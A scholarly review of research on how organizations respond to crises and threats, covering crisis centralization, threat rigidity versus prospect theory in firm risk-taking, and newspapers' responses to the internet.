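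The third paradox is that a plan for central control can prevent the improvisation that a crisis requires. 't Hart and colleagues suggested that people on the scene adapt more readily when no plan requires them to wait for orders. The gendarmes at Heizel had a chain of command for requesting orders, but no instructions for what to do if nobody answered.

Their own evidence also shows the danger of having no plan. In August 1973, a fire at the Summerland leisure center on the Isle of Man killed 50 people. Barry Turner and Brian Toft found that actions during the fire were almost wholly decentralized because the fire gradually destroyed any means of central control. They concluded that decisions about how to respond should have been centralized beforehand. Managers can decide in advance who sounds the alarm and which doors stay open, while leaving staff free to choose another exit if smoke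 blocks the first. Much therefore depends on whether a plan specifies what people may do on their own when they cannot reach their superiors.

### What the cases can establish

't Hart and colleagues chose cases to illustrate different responses, so their cases can't show how common each response is. If governments centralized in 90 of 100 crises, a researcher could still fill an article with the ten exceptions. The cases do refute the claim that governments always centralize, but the thesis is more plausible as a claim about what governments usually do, and testing that claim requires counting how often they centralize.

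The available records may also overrepresent failures of central control. Disasters with many deaths lead to inquiries, testimony and books, but few people study the chain of command when a minister takes charge of a chemical leak and no one is hurt.

This problem was smaller in Rosenthal's earlier Dutch work. Boin and colleagues point out that the Netherlands had few other postwar crises he could have included in his 1984 book. However, they also describe much of the early Dutch research as single, exploratory case studies. The 1993 article took its examples from several continents and from events as different as a spaceflight and a riot, so the pool of possible cases was far larger.

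A single event can also illustrate several responses. At Heizel, the gendarmes were paralyzed, the minister left a decision to others and the officials in the lounge overlooked the broadcast. When one disaster fits several headings, researchers may well disagree about how to classify it.

The hypotheses don't even fit all the cases that inspired them. The Dutch police had an elaborate formal procedure and very little time, which should have led to paralysis on the scene, but commanders picked up the telephone. 't Hart and colleagues cite NASA as a flexible, pragmatic organization, but describe its routine flight management as strictly planned and centralized. A fair test would classify each organization before anyone knew how it had responded, then track who made the largest decisions before, during and after the crisis.

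### Crises that cross borders

The 1993 article mostly concerned crises in which some government could take charge. Boin (2018), in *The Transboundary Crisis*, argued that often no government can do so when a crisis crosses borders, policy areas or the line between public and private organizations. Examples include the SARS virus, which spread from China to 37 countries, and the Icelandic volcanic ash that grounded flights in 2010.

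When a problem crosses organizational boundaries, governments can usually either coordinate, by negotiating who does what, or centralize, by giving one body authority over everyone involved. Negotiation is slow, and in a crisis that crosses these boundaries it may be unclear who should take part. Centralization is also difficult because governments rarely give such authority to an international organization. Boin cites Frontex, the European Union's border agency, which had no power to make decisions for member states and accomplished little when migration to Europe peaked in 2015.

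Collecting information in one place is also difficult. The United States opened a Homeland Security Operations Center in 2004, with hundreds of specialists and a huge budget, to provide an accurate picture of any crisis. When Hurricane Katrina struck the following year, reports of broken levees got lost in the center, and federal authorities took more than 24 hours to understand that New Orleans had flooded. The failure resembles the overload that earlier writers had described. Borders cannot explain it, because it happened inside one country.

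Boin also acknowledges exceptions. NATO members have agreed in advance to respond collectively to certain threats, and the European Central Bank became much more powerful during the financial crisis. The bank's case shows that authority can be centralized across borders, but the bank made decisions that many citizens considered unjust, with little democratic control. People who regard a decision-maker as illegitimate are less likely to cooperate, which makes the response less effective and damages trust further.

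The argument rests on reasoning and brief examples rather than a comparison of many crises. It concerns whether governments can centralize, and does not establish that a central authority would perform badly if they created one. In *Organizational synthesis in transboundary crises*, Moorkamp, Torenvlied and Kramer replied to Boin by reanalyzing three cases, including the Dutch military mission in Afghanistan. They proposed three principles for balancing centralization with autonomy and developing coordination as the response unfolds. They built on the sociologist James Thompson's idea of a "synthetic organization," a temporary structure that responders assemble during an emergency, which 't Hart and colleagues had also used to explain Apollo 13. On this view, responders need not settle the whole chain of command before they start.

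### The centralization reflex

Recent Dutch work has shifted its focus from what leaders do during a crisis to what governments build afterwards. Boin and colleagues use the term "centralization reflex" for the idea that officials manage a crisis better when powers are concentrated at the top. This habit of thought is the prescriptive half of the crisis-centralization thesis.

The influence of the crisis-centralization thesis has been traced through two decades of Dutch reforms. In May 2000, a fireworks depot exploded in a residential area of Enschede, killing 23 people and injuring about 950. A bar fire in Volendam the following New Year's Eve killed 14 young people and seriously injured more than 200. Inquiries found that local services had been unable to cope and needed to work together. The government moved the fire and emergency health services from municipalities to 25 safety regions.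 Under a law in force from 2010, the mayor of a region's largest city directs the response to a major crisis. These regional leaders later played a dominant part in carrying out the national response to COVID-19.

Terrorism led to a stronger shift toward national government. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the murders of the politician Pim Fortuyn and the filmmaker Theo van Gogh, and the Madrid bombings of 2004, the Dutch government created a national coordinator for counterterrorism within the Ministry of Justice. The coordinator's mandate soon grew to include public order and other safety and security matters. The organization now houses the national crisis center, which has considerable power in an emergency.

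The word "reflex" fits one of the two reforms better than the other. Sharing resources across a region was a reasoned response to a shortage the inquiries had documented, since a small town can't keep enough ambulances for 950 injured people. The growth of the coordinator's mandate is harder to explain as a reasoned response, because it went well beyond the terrorism that had justified the post. Both reforms permanently centralized powers that might once have moved upward only during an emergency.

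Boin and colleagues connect this trend with "crisification," the habit of describing more and more problems as crises. Articles containing both "crisis" and "policy" became more common in four Dutch newspapers from 2006, without a matching rise in major crises. They list 13 major crises for 2000 to 2010 and ten for 2011 to 2022. The list may miss some recent ones, because an event qualified only if it reappeared in the newspapers two to five years later. If perceived crises strengthen executives, leaders who want more power have a reason to call a problem a crisis, or to let it grow until others do.

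Boin and colleagues say they cannot prove a causal link between crisification and growing executive powers, and they offer their account as an interpretation. Terrorist attacks abroad, failures at home and the wish to look decisive all encouraged stronger executive powers during those years. Boin and colleagues also find it hard to say whether the new structures have improved Dutch crisis management.

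## Whether threatened organizations take more risks or fewer, 1992 onward

When an organization moves power to the top, the people there may take more risks or fewer. The threat-rigidity model suggests that they will usually take fewer, because a threatened organization falls back on what it knows. Two older theories suggest that people who are doing badly take more risks. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied shipyards, mutual funds and small consultancies, among others, to find out when each prediction holds.

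### Why poor performance might encourage risk

Richard Cyert and James March published the behavioral theory of the firm in 1963. In their theory, managers look for a solution when performance falls below the organization's aspiration level, the performance it regards as satisfactory, and stop looking once performance is satisfactory again. Cyert and March called this "problemistic" search. A shipyard, for example, reconsiders its methods only when it misses its profit target. Researchers now call the study of such responses performance-feedback theory.

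Managers can take their aspiration level from what similar organizations achieve or from their own organization's past. For the past, researchers usually assume that the level adapts each year:

new aspiration = a × old aspiration + (1 − a) × latest performance

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1, and a high value means managers are slow to revise their standards. Suppose a firm that aspired to 10 performs at 4. If *a* is 0.9, its new aspiration is 9.4, but if *a* is 0.1, it drops to 4.6. In the second case, performing at 4 again the next year would leave the firm only 0.6 short. Managers who adjust this quickly may never see a large shortfall during a slow decline.

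Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how individuals judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A loss weighs about twice as much as an equal gain, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. As a simple illustration, suppose a gain of x is worth √x and a loss of x is worth −2√x. A firm that performs at 4 against an aspiration of 10 is 6 short, which is worth about −4.9. A gamble with equal chances of ending at 10 or −2 has the same average result, 4, but its outcomes are worth 0 and about −6.9, which average about −3.5. The firm would therefore prefer the gamble to staying at 4. A firm 6 points above its aspiration would turn down a gamble of the same size.

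Later researchers merged the two theories and treated change and risk as the same thing. Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno (2014), in *Disentangling Risk and Change*, point out that Cyert and March's propositions about change did not mention risk. Cyert and March expected managers to search in a simple-minded way, starting close to the problem, where they will often find something familiar. Their theory is therefore closer to threat rigidity than the usual account suggests, and threat rigidity conflicts more sharply with prospect theory.

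### Attention to aspiration or to survival

March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, compared formal theories of choice with how executives think about risk. The managers they interviewed thought that missing a target justified taking risks, as prospect theory predicts. According to George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (2006), the same managers also thought risk more justified when large assets made them confident of keeping control of the firm's future. A firm in trouble often has both a missed target and few assets, so the first view would justify more risk and the second less.

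In 1992, March and Shapira proposed the shifting-focus model to explain why threatened organizations sometimes take more risks and sometimes fewer. In the model, managers shift their attention between the aspiration level and the survival point, the level of performance or resources below which the organization fails. When they focus on the aspiration level, they take more risk the further they fall below it, but when they focus on the survival point, they take less risk the closer they come to it.

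Suppose two firms both perform at 4 and aspire to 10. One has few reserves and fails if performance drops below 2, while the other can absorb heavy losses and fails only below −20. If managers attend to either the survival point or the aspiration level, whichever is closer, those at the poorer firm focus on the survival point, 2 away, and those at the richer firm focus on the aspiration level, 6 away. A gamble with equal chances of 10 and −2 would ruin the poorer firm half the time, but the richer firm would survive either result. The poorer firm therefore protects itself and the richer one gambles, although their current performance is the same.

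The rule that managers watch the closer point is a later addition, and March and Shapira allowed for several other rules. Without such a rule, a researcher could infer the focus of attention from the behavior and so explain any result. Experiments avoid this problem by directing people's attention. *Aspirations or survival* (Ross, 2021) reports four studies in which attention to the survival point reversed the usual effect of falling short of an aspiration.

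### Japanese shipbuilders, 1974 to 1995

Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found only six earlier studies showing that performance below the aspiration level affected how much risk firms took. Four reported that firms took more risk, and two reported that they took less. Closeness to failure did not explain the difference. In one study, firms with the worst bankruptcy scores took more risk, while in another, firms whose sales had fallen in at least four of seven years took less.

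Audia and Greve expected firm size to matter, because a large firm has more resources and so a lower survival point. They followed 11 publicly listed Japanese shipbuilders for a total of 178 firm-years (a firm-year is one firm observed for one year). Expanding a shipyard is risky because demand for ships fluctuates and the specialized machinery is hard to sell. The firms had also guaranteed their workers lifetime employment, so they could not simply dismiss new staff if orders fell.

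The study measured expansion in five ways: the value of a firm's machinery, the value of its other real assets, its number of workers, the number of functions it added, such as ship repair, and the number it dropped. Audia and Greve analyzed machinery alone and also combined all five measures into a score that depended mainly on assets and workers. The table shows how each outcome responded when returns were below the firm's own historical aspiration level.

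| Outcome | Measure of performance | Coefficient, smallest firm | Coefficient, largest firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Return on equity | 0.744 | −2.670 |
| Machinery | Return on assets | 3.989 | −14.808 |
| Overall expansion | Return on equity | 1.295 | −1.271 |
| Overall expansion | Return on assets | 4.216 | −6.246 |

A positive coefficient means that the firm expanded less as its returns fell further below its aspiration, and a negative one means that it expanded more. The largest firm's coefficient is the smallest firm's plus the effect of size, which in the first row gives 0.744 − 3.414 = −2.670. Because the study measured machinery in logarithms, the coefficients can be converted to percentages. If return on equity fell a further 10 percentage points, the smallest firm, with 538 employees, would have about 7 percent less machinery than otherwise, and the largest, Mitsubishi,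 with 78,104 employees, would have about 31 percent more.

The small firms' caution is statistically significant in all four rows. The large firms' boldness is less certain, and in the last row could easily be due to chance. The size at which firms switch from caution to boldness also varies. With return on equity, the estimates imply a switch at about 1,600 employees for machinery but about 6,600 for overall expansion. A yard with 3,000 workers would therefore respond to poor returns by buying more machinery but expanding less overall.

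Lack of ready cash does not fully explain the small firms' restraint, because Audia and Greve controlled for cash flow. They also found that expansion raised small firms' debts and the share of their cash that went on interest, but had no such effect on large firms. This supports the idea that small firms had more to fear from a failed expansion, so their restraint, like that of the firms affected by the trade-secret rulings, may have been a reasoned decision.

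The sample provides the least evidence about the firms in most danger, because Audia and Greve could not get accounts for 12 unlisted builders, two of which failed during the period. Size can also reflect other advantages, such as easier access to loans.

### New firms in Sweden

Performance below the aspiration level had much the same effect among 23,286 new Swedish firms as in the shipyards. New and small firms cut back their organic growth (growth that doesn't come from buying other companies), while larger and older firms grew faster. The comparison is useful because many new firms are far smaller than any shipbuilder, and Audia and Greve had been unsure whether their result would hold at that size.

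*Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival* (Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie, 2016) complicates this with evidence from a similar population. It followed 14,760 Swedish professional services ventures, most of which started with fewer than two employees, for their first eight years or until they closed. When a venture's survival was in danger, its owner was more likely to seek growth than to close it, especially if the venture was older. Under such a threat, owners of larger ventures were less likely to close or to seek growth.

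Under the shifting-focus model, as Audia and Greve applied it, very small firms in danger should avoid expansion. The difference may arise because a shipbuilder can decline to build a dock and carry on as before, while a consultant who is running out of money may have to find more clients or close. Winning another client also costs much less than building a dock and is easier to reverse. For such an owner, growth may be the cautious choice, in which case it would be a mistake to count it as risk-taking.

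### Threats to control and threats to resources

Another way to reconcile the theories is to distinguish threats by what they endanger. The original experiments on prospect theory involved losses of money or lives, with known odds. The studies behind the threat-rigidity model mostly involved chaotic situations that people could neither predict nor influence. George and colleagues therefore proposed that decision-makers act unconventionally when threatened with losing resources and conventionally when threatened with losing control.

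In one of George and colleagues' examples, a university that stood to lose funding adopted new budgeting practices. In another, by contrast, activist organizations that wanted to keep control adopted the structures and procedures their supporters expected. When managers can't tell which kind of threat they face, George and colleagues expect them to separate substance from appearance, for instance by making a real change while keeping conventional symbols.

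Their paper is theoretical, but the results for threats in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* are consistent with it. Managers also seem to distinguish between the two kinds of threat to some extent. In earlier studies that George and colleagues cite, ratings of the two correlated at .50 to .56, so each accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in the other.

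The distinction between losing money and losing control probably matters least for firms in the most danger. A firm that runs out of money also loses control, because its creditors start to make its decisions. George and colleagues accept that under extreme loss and uncertainty, prospect theory's predictions resemble those of threat rigidity.

### Risk without change, and change without risk

Risk is the spread of possible outcomes, and a firm can increase it without changing anything. Kacperczyk and colleagues give the example of a firm that stays the same while its market changes quickly. A firm can also change without adding much risk, for instance by buying a standard commodity from a different supplier. Most studies of poor performance had recorded a change, such as an acquisition or a new factory, and assumed that it was risky. Kacperczyk and colleagues count Audia and Greve's study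 among these.

Mutual funds allow a cleaner test because managers can calculate a portfolio's risk in advance and because risk is clearly distinct from change. Kacperczyk and colleagues used data on 3,225 actively managed American funds from 1980 to 2006. Managers tended to take more risk when their fund did worse than others in the same company, but when it did worse than funds at other companies, they tended to make changes that did not necessarily add risk.

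Their explanation is that a manager who trails colleagues in the same organization may fear for their own job, whereas poor results against competitors suggest that the organization has a problem. Risky changes were most common when a fund trailed its sister funds but beat its outside competitors, so that the manager looked weak but the organization looked healthy. They were less common when a fund trailed both, although that might seem the greater threat.

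This helps explain why prospect theory fits some organizations better than others. The theory describes a person facing a loss. A fund manager is one person with a portfolio and a job to protect, while a shipyard's expansion involves many people. Greve's related research on shipbuilding, published in 2003, also suggests that poor results may change some of a firm's decisions but not others. Low performance led firms to spend more on research and development but had no effect on whether they launched innovations.

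### Wanting to take a risk and being able to

A desperate firm may want to take risks but be unable to borrow the money to do so. Ref, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Motivation and Ability*, argue that much earlier work failed to separate the motivation to take risks from the ability to take them. Using experiments and company data, they found that motivation generally rises as performance falls further below the aspiration level, while ability shrinks. Firms therefore take the greatest risks when they are moderately below their aspiration level, because they then have some of both.

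In three further experiments, reported in an appendix to *Motivation and Ability*, people with management experience decided how much of an imaginary firm's resources to put into a risky initiative. In one experiment, all 200 participants had $300,000 to allocate, but their firms' aspirations ranged from $315,000 to $800,000. Participants whose firms had higher aspirations, and so larger shortfalls, put a larger share at risk. Since everyone had the same resources, differences in wealth could not explain the result.

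In another experiment, participants managed imaginary firms that had either $180,000 or $900,000 and were either slightly or far below their aspiration. Managers of the richer firms put 22 percent at risk when the shortfall was small and 37 percent when it was large. For managers of the poorer firms, the share rose from 26 to 34 percent. The weaker response of the poorer firms fits the shifting-focus model, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .053). But they still took more risk when far below their aspiration, whereas Audia and Greve's smallest shipbuilders took less. Perhaps the managers of small yards wanted to expand but could not. The participants also could not lose their own savings in an imaginary bankruptcy, so the experiment may overstate how much risk real managers want to take.

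Averages also hide large differences between people. In the last experiment, 289 participants each made decisions for five firms with increasing shortfalls. A search for patterns in their decisions, made after the experiment, gave these results for all but the most extreme shortfall:

| Risk-taking as the shortfall grew | What the manager seems to have watched | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
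| Fell throughout | Survival point | 8% |
| Rose throughout | Aspiration level | 19% |
| Rose, then fell | Aspiration level, then survival point | 33% |
| Fell, then rose | Survival point, then aspiration level | 15% |

The other quarter or so fitted none of these patterns. Only about a fifth of the managers behaved as a simple reading of prospect theory predicts, and even fewer behaved as if they thought only of survival. March and Shapira had described the most common pattern, but more than half of the managers who showed it became bolder again when their firm was close to failure, perhaps because they felt they had little left to lose. If real executives differ this much, an organization's response to a threat may depend heavily on who is in charge.

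Researchers still disagree about how motivation itself changes as performance falls. Eggers and Kaul, in an earlier paper also titled *Motivation and Ability*, studied radical inventions by established firms and argued that the motivation to pursue them is strongest when performance is moderately below the aspiration level and weakens as it falls further. *Missed It By 'That Much'* (2026) draws on gambling research to argue that firms take disproportionate risks when they have just missed their aspiration, because near misses are so frustrating. Both proposals place the peak in risk-taking well before survival is in doubt.

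### How consistent the findings are

*Unfinished business* (Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler, 2023), the largest synthesis of this research, combined 516 results from 205 studies covering almost 3.4 million firm-years. Organizations responded more as performance fell further below aspirations, with an average correlation of −0.076 (negative because lower performance goes with more response). The correlation is clearly different from zero, but squaring it shows that shortfalls account for only about 0.6 percent of the variation in what organizations do.

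The average result fits the behavioral theory better than threat rigidity, but the support is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler pooled search, strategic change, research spending and risk-taking, so a firm that commissions a study of its problems counts as responding, as does one that stakes its future on a new product. An average across all firms is also weak evidence about the firms for which the shifting-focus model predicts caution, the few near their survival point.

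Other syntheses found wide variation. Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, grouped 263 results from 156 studies by factors such as the type of response and the firm's age and ownership. The average effects ranged from −0.106 to 0.055, so even their direction varied. Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler (2021), in *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, reviewed 113 studies and concluded that differences in conditions and in the actions measured could largely explain the conflicting results. These reviews draw on much the same literature, so they do not independently confirm one another.

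*Unfinished business* also suggests that managers' backgrounds matter. The correlation was weaker in studies that took account of a chief executive's time in the job (−0.059) than in those that did not (−0.110). It was stronger in studies that took account of education or specialist expertise (−0.166, compared with −0.078). Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler argue that executives with long experience in a post become overconfident and dismiss bad results. However, they compared studies that included these variables with studies that left them out, rather than experienced managers with inexperienced ones, and the two sets of studies may well have differed in other ways.

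The findings are inconsistent partly because researchers define aspirations differently. Zhou, Hahn and Lehman (2022), in *Towards a Multi-Dimensional Perspective of Performance Feedback and Risk Taking*, found that some base them on current performance and others on accumulated wealth. After one bad year, a rich firm is below its aspiration on the first definition but may be far above it on the second.

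### Why caution is not the same as rigidity

A familiar response can still be risky. If a company has grown for twenty years by buying its rivals, its best-learned response to falling profits may be another large acquisition, which is both rigid and risky. A company that has never rented out spare factory space might start doing so for steady income, which would be new and safe. A researcher who measured only risk would wrongly classify the first company as flexible and the second as rigid.

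Keeping to the old course can also be the riskier choice. Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024), in *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, gave 150 Americans six business scenarios, each presented as either a threat or an opportunity, and asked whether they would innovate. Participants chose to innovate in 65 percent of the threats and 72 percent of the opportunities. They saw innovation as the more uncertain option in 66 percent of the threats and 74 percent of the opportunities. A manager who believes that the old product is doomed and still refuses to replace it is taking a risk. But in most of the threats, participants thought innovation was more uncertain, so their reluctance was mainly ordinary caution.

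Among another 150 people, the gap was wider, with 58 percent under threat and 77 percent for opportunities. These participants also expected to regret a failed innovation more if the firm had faced a threat. Zürn and colleagues present the results as experimental evidence that threats cause rigidity. But they compared threats with opportunities and had no neutral condition, so opportunities may have made people bolder while threats had no effect. The participants also came from the general public, and they decided alone, so the results can't show whether threats shift control within an organization.

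A firm may also become cautious because its managers have lost power. *How aspiration and expectation shortfalls drive strategic investments* examined large American companies from 1992 to 2010. Missing their aspirations made companies more likely to raise strategic investment, but missing expectations lowered it, which the study attributes to managers losing power and discretion. If that is right, investment could have fallen even if managers were as willing as ever to take risks.

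The strongest sign that fear itself reduces risk-taking comes from American football. A team on its fourth and last attempt to advance the ball can kick it away or gamble on keeping it. According to SUFE's *New study refutes traditional theories of executive risk-taking* (2026), Schumacher, Keck and Gupta analyzed nearly 40,000 such decisions made in the National Football League between 2009 and 2018. Teams that were behind gambled significantly less after a mass shooting or terrorist attack within 100 miles. In laboratory experiments, people who had seen intense images of violence also took fewer risks after poor results.

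An attack in the same region doesn't change a play's odds or bring the team closer to bankruptcy, so calculations about survival can't easily explain the coaches' caution. The finding supports one part of the threat-rigidity model, the link from anxiety to safer choices, but it doesn't show that the coaches considered fewer options or consulted fewer people.

The same gap exists in the data of Audia and Greve, who suggested that the small shipbuilders held back either because stressed managers could not think of risky options or because they thought of them and chose safety. Only the first is threat rigidity in the full sense, and the financial accounts of a shipyard that did not expand look the same in both cases. Minutes of board meetings could help to distinguish the two. If the directors discussed a new dock, heard from the yard's engineers and the bank, and then voted it down, they were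 cautious. If nobody raised the idea, although the same board had debated several such plans in better years, rigidity is much more plausible.

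## Investment and routines in newspapers facing the internet, 1990s to 2005

A threatened firm can invest heavily in something new and still work as it did before. Clark Gilbert, a management researcher, saw this repeatedly when he studied how newspapers responded to the internet. In *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), he therefore distinguished two kinds of inertia. Resource rigidity is a failure to change where an organization invests its money, staff and attention, as when a newspaper refuses to pay for a website. Routine rigidity is a failure to change the processes that use those investments, as when a newspaper hires 30 people for its website and has them copy in articles from the morning edition.

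Gilbert wanted to resolve a contradiction in earlier research. Some studies had found that established firms acted on a new technology only once they felt threatened, as prospect theory suggests. Others had found that threat made firms rigid, as the 1981 model predicts. Both findings could be right if the researchers had looked at different things, since a threatened newspaper might change its budget rapidly without changing how its newsroom worked. The carburetor makers that Furr and Snow studied may have done the reverse, adopting new methods but keeping their old investments.

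### Eight newspapers go online

Gilbert studied eight newspapers that belonged to four companies. He conducted 62 interviews, collected 33 internal documents and observed 24 events, such as meetings. The documents help check the interviews, because managers tend to remember having been right. For example, a publisher may sincerely recall always having believed in the internet, but a budget memo from the time can show otherwise.

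Gilbert coded managers' statements about the internet as expressing threat or opportunity. He took the distinction from Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson, who held that people see an issue as a threat when it looks negative, likely to bring losses and hard to control, and as an opportunity when it looks positive, likely to bring gains and controllable. "Free listings will take our advertisers and we can't stop them" would count as threat, and "we can reach people who never bought the paper" as opportunity. The coding works well when these features occur together, but it is less clear how to code a manager who expects heavy losses and feels able to prevent them.

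Proposals for online projects stalled, often for two years, as long as managers felt no threat. Managers could agree that the internet was promising and still give the money to the printed paper. To explain such choices, Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower had argued in 1996 that a firm's existing customers and investors steer its spending toward the products those customers already buy.

Once managers felt threatened, they quickly increased spending on the online business, by up to 400 percent. But headquarters took control of it, and local experiments ended. Most of the sites republished the printed paper, which often supplied more than 85 percent of their content. Newspaper sites had typically developed one new category of revenue, while new entrants to the online market had more than five.

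Gilbert's field evidence for threat rigidity is unusually complete because he observed both that control had moved upward and that experiments had stopped. It also shows why a large budget is a poor sign of flexibility, since the money may pay for more of the familiar response.

But the size of the budget could also explain some of the centralization. Headquarters would probably supervise any project more closely after its budget grew fivefold, even if nobody felt threatened. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know whether headquarters stepped in before the budget grew, or find a newspaper that spent as much although its managers did not feel threatened.

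The measures of routine rigidity also differ in strength. A high share of printed content online was not necessarily a mistake, because republishing articles cost very little and many readers wanted the same news on a screen. The narrow range of revenue sources is stronger evidence of rigidity, but the comparison with new entrants favors the entrants, which had no print revenue and had to find other income or close.

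### Separate units

One newspaper, which Gilbert called Press B, avoided this pattern. It took advice from outsiders and put its online business in a separate unit from the start. Three other newspapers first ran their online businesses as part of the paper and did better after separating them. Gilbert concluded that a newspaper needed a sense of threat to invest in the internet, and a separate unit to keep the threat from determining how people used the money.

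The remedy requires one company to see the same technology as both a threat and an opportunity. This is possible when its managers judge the technology from different starting points, which prospect theory calls reference points. Suppose a newspaper earns $20 million a year from classified advertising and expects to lose $8 million of it to the internet, while a new website could earn $3 million. For the print managers, the best available result is still a loss of $5 million, so they have reason to use the site to protect the paper, for instance by selling online space only to people who also buy a printed advertisement. The head of a separate unit starts from zero, so the same $3 million is a gain, and the most attractive customers may be businesses that never advertised in the paper.

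A follow-up study, *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit*, examined one newspaper organization's response to digital publishing over time and at several levels. It concluded that the two views can coexist when a firm creates distinct subunits, because the people in each unit then have little need to reconcile them. The publisher still has to reconcile them, however, by paying for the digital unit out of fear of the internet and then leaving it alone to pursue projects that may hurt the paper.

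The 1981 model predicts that a threatened headquarters will want more control, which would make such restraint difficult. This may be why outside advice mattered at Press B. Advisers whose careers did not depend on the printed paper could propose a separate unit before headquarters got used to running the online business. But Press B had both the advisers and the separate unit, so we can't tell from its success how much either contributed.

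### How far the newspaper evidence goes

Gilbert chose the eight newspapers for contrast, so they can't show how often newspapers in general behaved this way. They also belonged to only four companies, so papers with the same owner were not independent cases.

Some of the figures came from the newspapers themselves, and a manager who had fought for a separate unit had reason to present its results favorably. Firms may also have counted online revenue differently when an advertiser bought print and website space together. The results of the three newspapers that separated later are also hard to interpret, because they might have improved anyway as internet use grew and staff gained experience.

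Gilbert measured outcomes up to 2000, before the worst of the industry's decline. *Unpacking the Disruption Process* (Cozzolino, Verona and Rothaermel, 2018) reports that Italian newspapers' print advertising revenue fell by 41 percent between 2000 and 2012, and that online advertising still brought in only 10 to 15 percent of the total in 2015. A website with five sources of revenue in 2000 was more inventive than one with a single source, but it may have done little to save its owner.

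### Does money require a threat?

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to replicate Gilbert's study using many years of data on German book retailers facing online sales and on European mobile telephone companies. Some of their findings did not fit Gilbert's. The companies' behavior made more sense when König and colleagues considered separately whether managers expected a gain or a loss and how much control they thought they had, rather than placing them on a single scale from threat to opportunity.

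Expecting an imminent loss led managers to invest only when they felt moderately in control. This is plausible, since booksellers may see no point in spending if they feel helpless and no need to if they feel fully in control. Expecting a gain could also lead managers to invest, at least when they considered the change especially relevant and felt strongly in control of it. This contradicts Gilbert's claim that only a sense of threat overcomes resource rigidity.

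König and colleagues also found that rigidity in investment and rigidity in routines can increase together. At the newspapers Gilbert studied, threat led managers to spend more, even as routines became more rigid. In the later study, managers who expected a loss and felt little control could withhold money. This made routines harder to change, since a bookseller, for example, can hardly learn to run a website without a budget for one.

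Their revised theory could explain why threat seems to free some firms and paralyze others. It resembles the proposal by George and colleagues that threats to resources and threats to control have different effects, but it allows one manager to perceive both at once. However, König and colleagues developed the theory from the same cases that exposed the problems with Gilbert's, so it needs a test on other firms. The entry *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* in FORRT's catalog of replications lists only this attempt to repeat Gilbert's study and records its outcome as mixed.

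The Italian publisher GEDI, which owns the newspaper *La Repubblica*, is a more detailed example of investment without a threat. Cozzolino and colleagues used interviews, internal documents and observation to follow GEDI's response to the internet from 1995 to 2017. In 1996, GEDI covered a national election online in real time. The audience's response persuaded top management to assign three journalists to a website, which opened the following year. *Corriere della Sera*, a rival with similar resources, did not produce articles specifically for the web until 2001. In 1999, GEDI founded a technology subsidiary, Kataweb, which employed 100 people and offered blogging tools, e-mail and internet telephony. Kataweb also adapted software from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that about 4,200 school newspapers came to use.

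Cozzolino and colleagues interpret this period as a response to opportunity. They associate a sense of threat with a later period, when entrants such as Google and Facebook had become stronger and GEDI turned to alliances and acquisitions. The early investment stopped after internet shares collapsed, two weeks before Kataweb was due to be listed on the stock exchange. GEDI gave up internet telephony and online retailing, and made no new digital investments until almost 2005. Gilbert's argument may therefore hold in a weaker form, in which opportunity can start an investment but a threat is better at sustaining it through a bad year. One publisher is not enough evidence to establish this, particularly because the researchers chose it for having adopted new technology early.

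At GEDI, old routines also persisted without a threat. In 1995, the company learned of another MIT prototype, a personalized news service, and two years later it tried to turn the prototype into a business. According to GEDI's multimedia strategist, MIT had an open-source software culture, but GEDI formed a strict and costly partnership with Microsoft that prevented the necessary experiments. The strategist said management allowed experiments only "in the old way." This happened during the period of opportunity, so threat may worsen routine rigidity without being its only cause.

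In a larger study of 1,196 Norwegian companies, Saebi, Lien and Foss (2017) found that firms were more likely to adapt their business models when they perceived threats than when they perceived opportunities. This is hard to reconcile with routine rigidity, because changing a business model (roughly, how a firm creates value for customers and earns money from it) would normally change some routines. But a newspaper can start charging for its website without changing how its journalists work. Saebi and colleagues also found more adaptation among firms whose strategy had been to develop new markets than among firms that had defended an existing position, so a firm's response depends partly on what it was used to doing.

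### Drug companies and gene therapy

*Decoding the Adaptability–Rigidity Puzzle* (Kapoor and Klueter, 2015) provides better evidence on separation because it compares two new technologies in the same firms. Monoclonal antibodies and gene therapy both became promising treatments around 1990, and both required biological knowledge that chemistry-based drug companies lacked. Antibodies suited the companies' existing business because many patients take them repeatedly for years. Gene therapy is typically given once or very infrequently to a small group of patients, which makes it hard to price.

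The study covered 45 large drug companies from 1989 to 2008. Kapoor and Klueter counted the research each company had done in the previous three years and checked whether it then began preclinical trials, the laboratory and animal tests that come before trials in people. Such a trial costs between $1 million and $15 million, and managers treat starting one as the decision to try to turn a discovery into a product.

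They used logistic regression, in which a coefficient of *b* multiplies the odds of an event by e^b. For research alliances in gene therapy, *b* was 0.618, so each additional alliance raised the odds of starting a trial by about 86 percent. A company with a 20 percent chance of starting one that year would have about a 32 percent chance with one more alliance. The table converts the other coefficients in the same way.

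| Each additional item in the previous three years | Change in odds, antibodies | Change in odds, gene therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patent from in-house research | +6% | 0% (not significant) |
| Scientific publication from in-house research | +2% | −1% (not significant) |
| Contract for outside research | +62% | +15% (not significant) |
| Research alliance | +69% | +86% |
| Acquisition of a company with the technology | +56% (weakly significant) | +125% |

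The contrast between the columns is more informative than the contrast between the rows, which are not comparable because an acquisition is a far larger commitment than a patent. In-house research led to trials of antibodies but not of gene therapies, although the companies had paid for both. Alliances and acquisitions led to trials of gene therapies as well.

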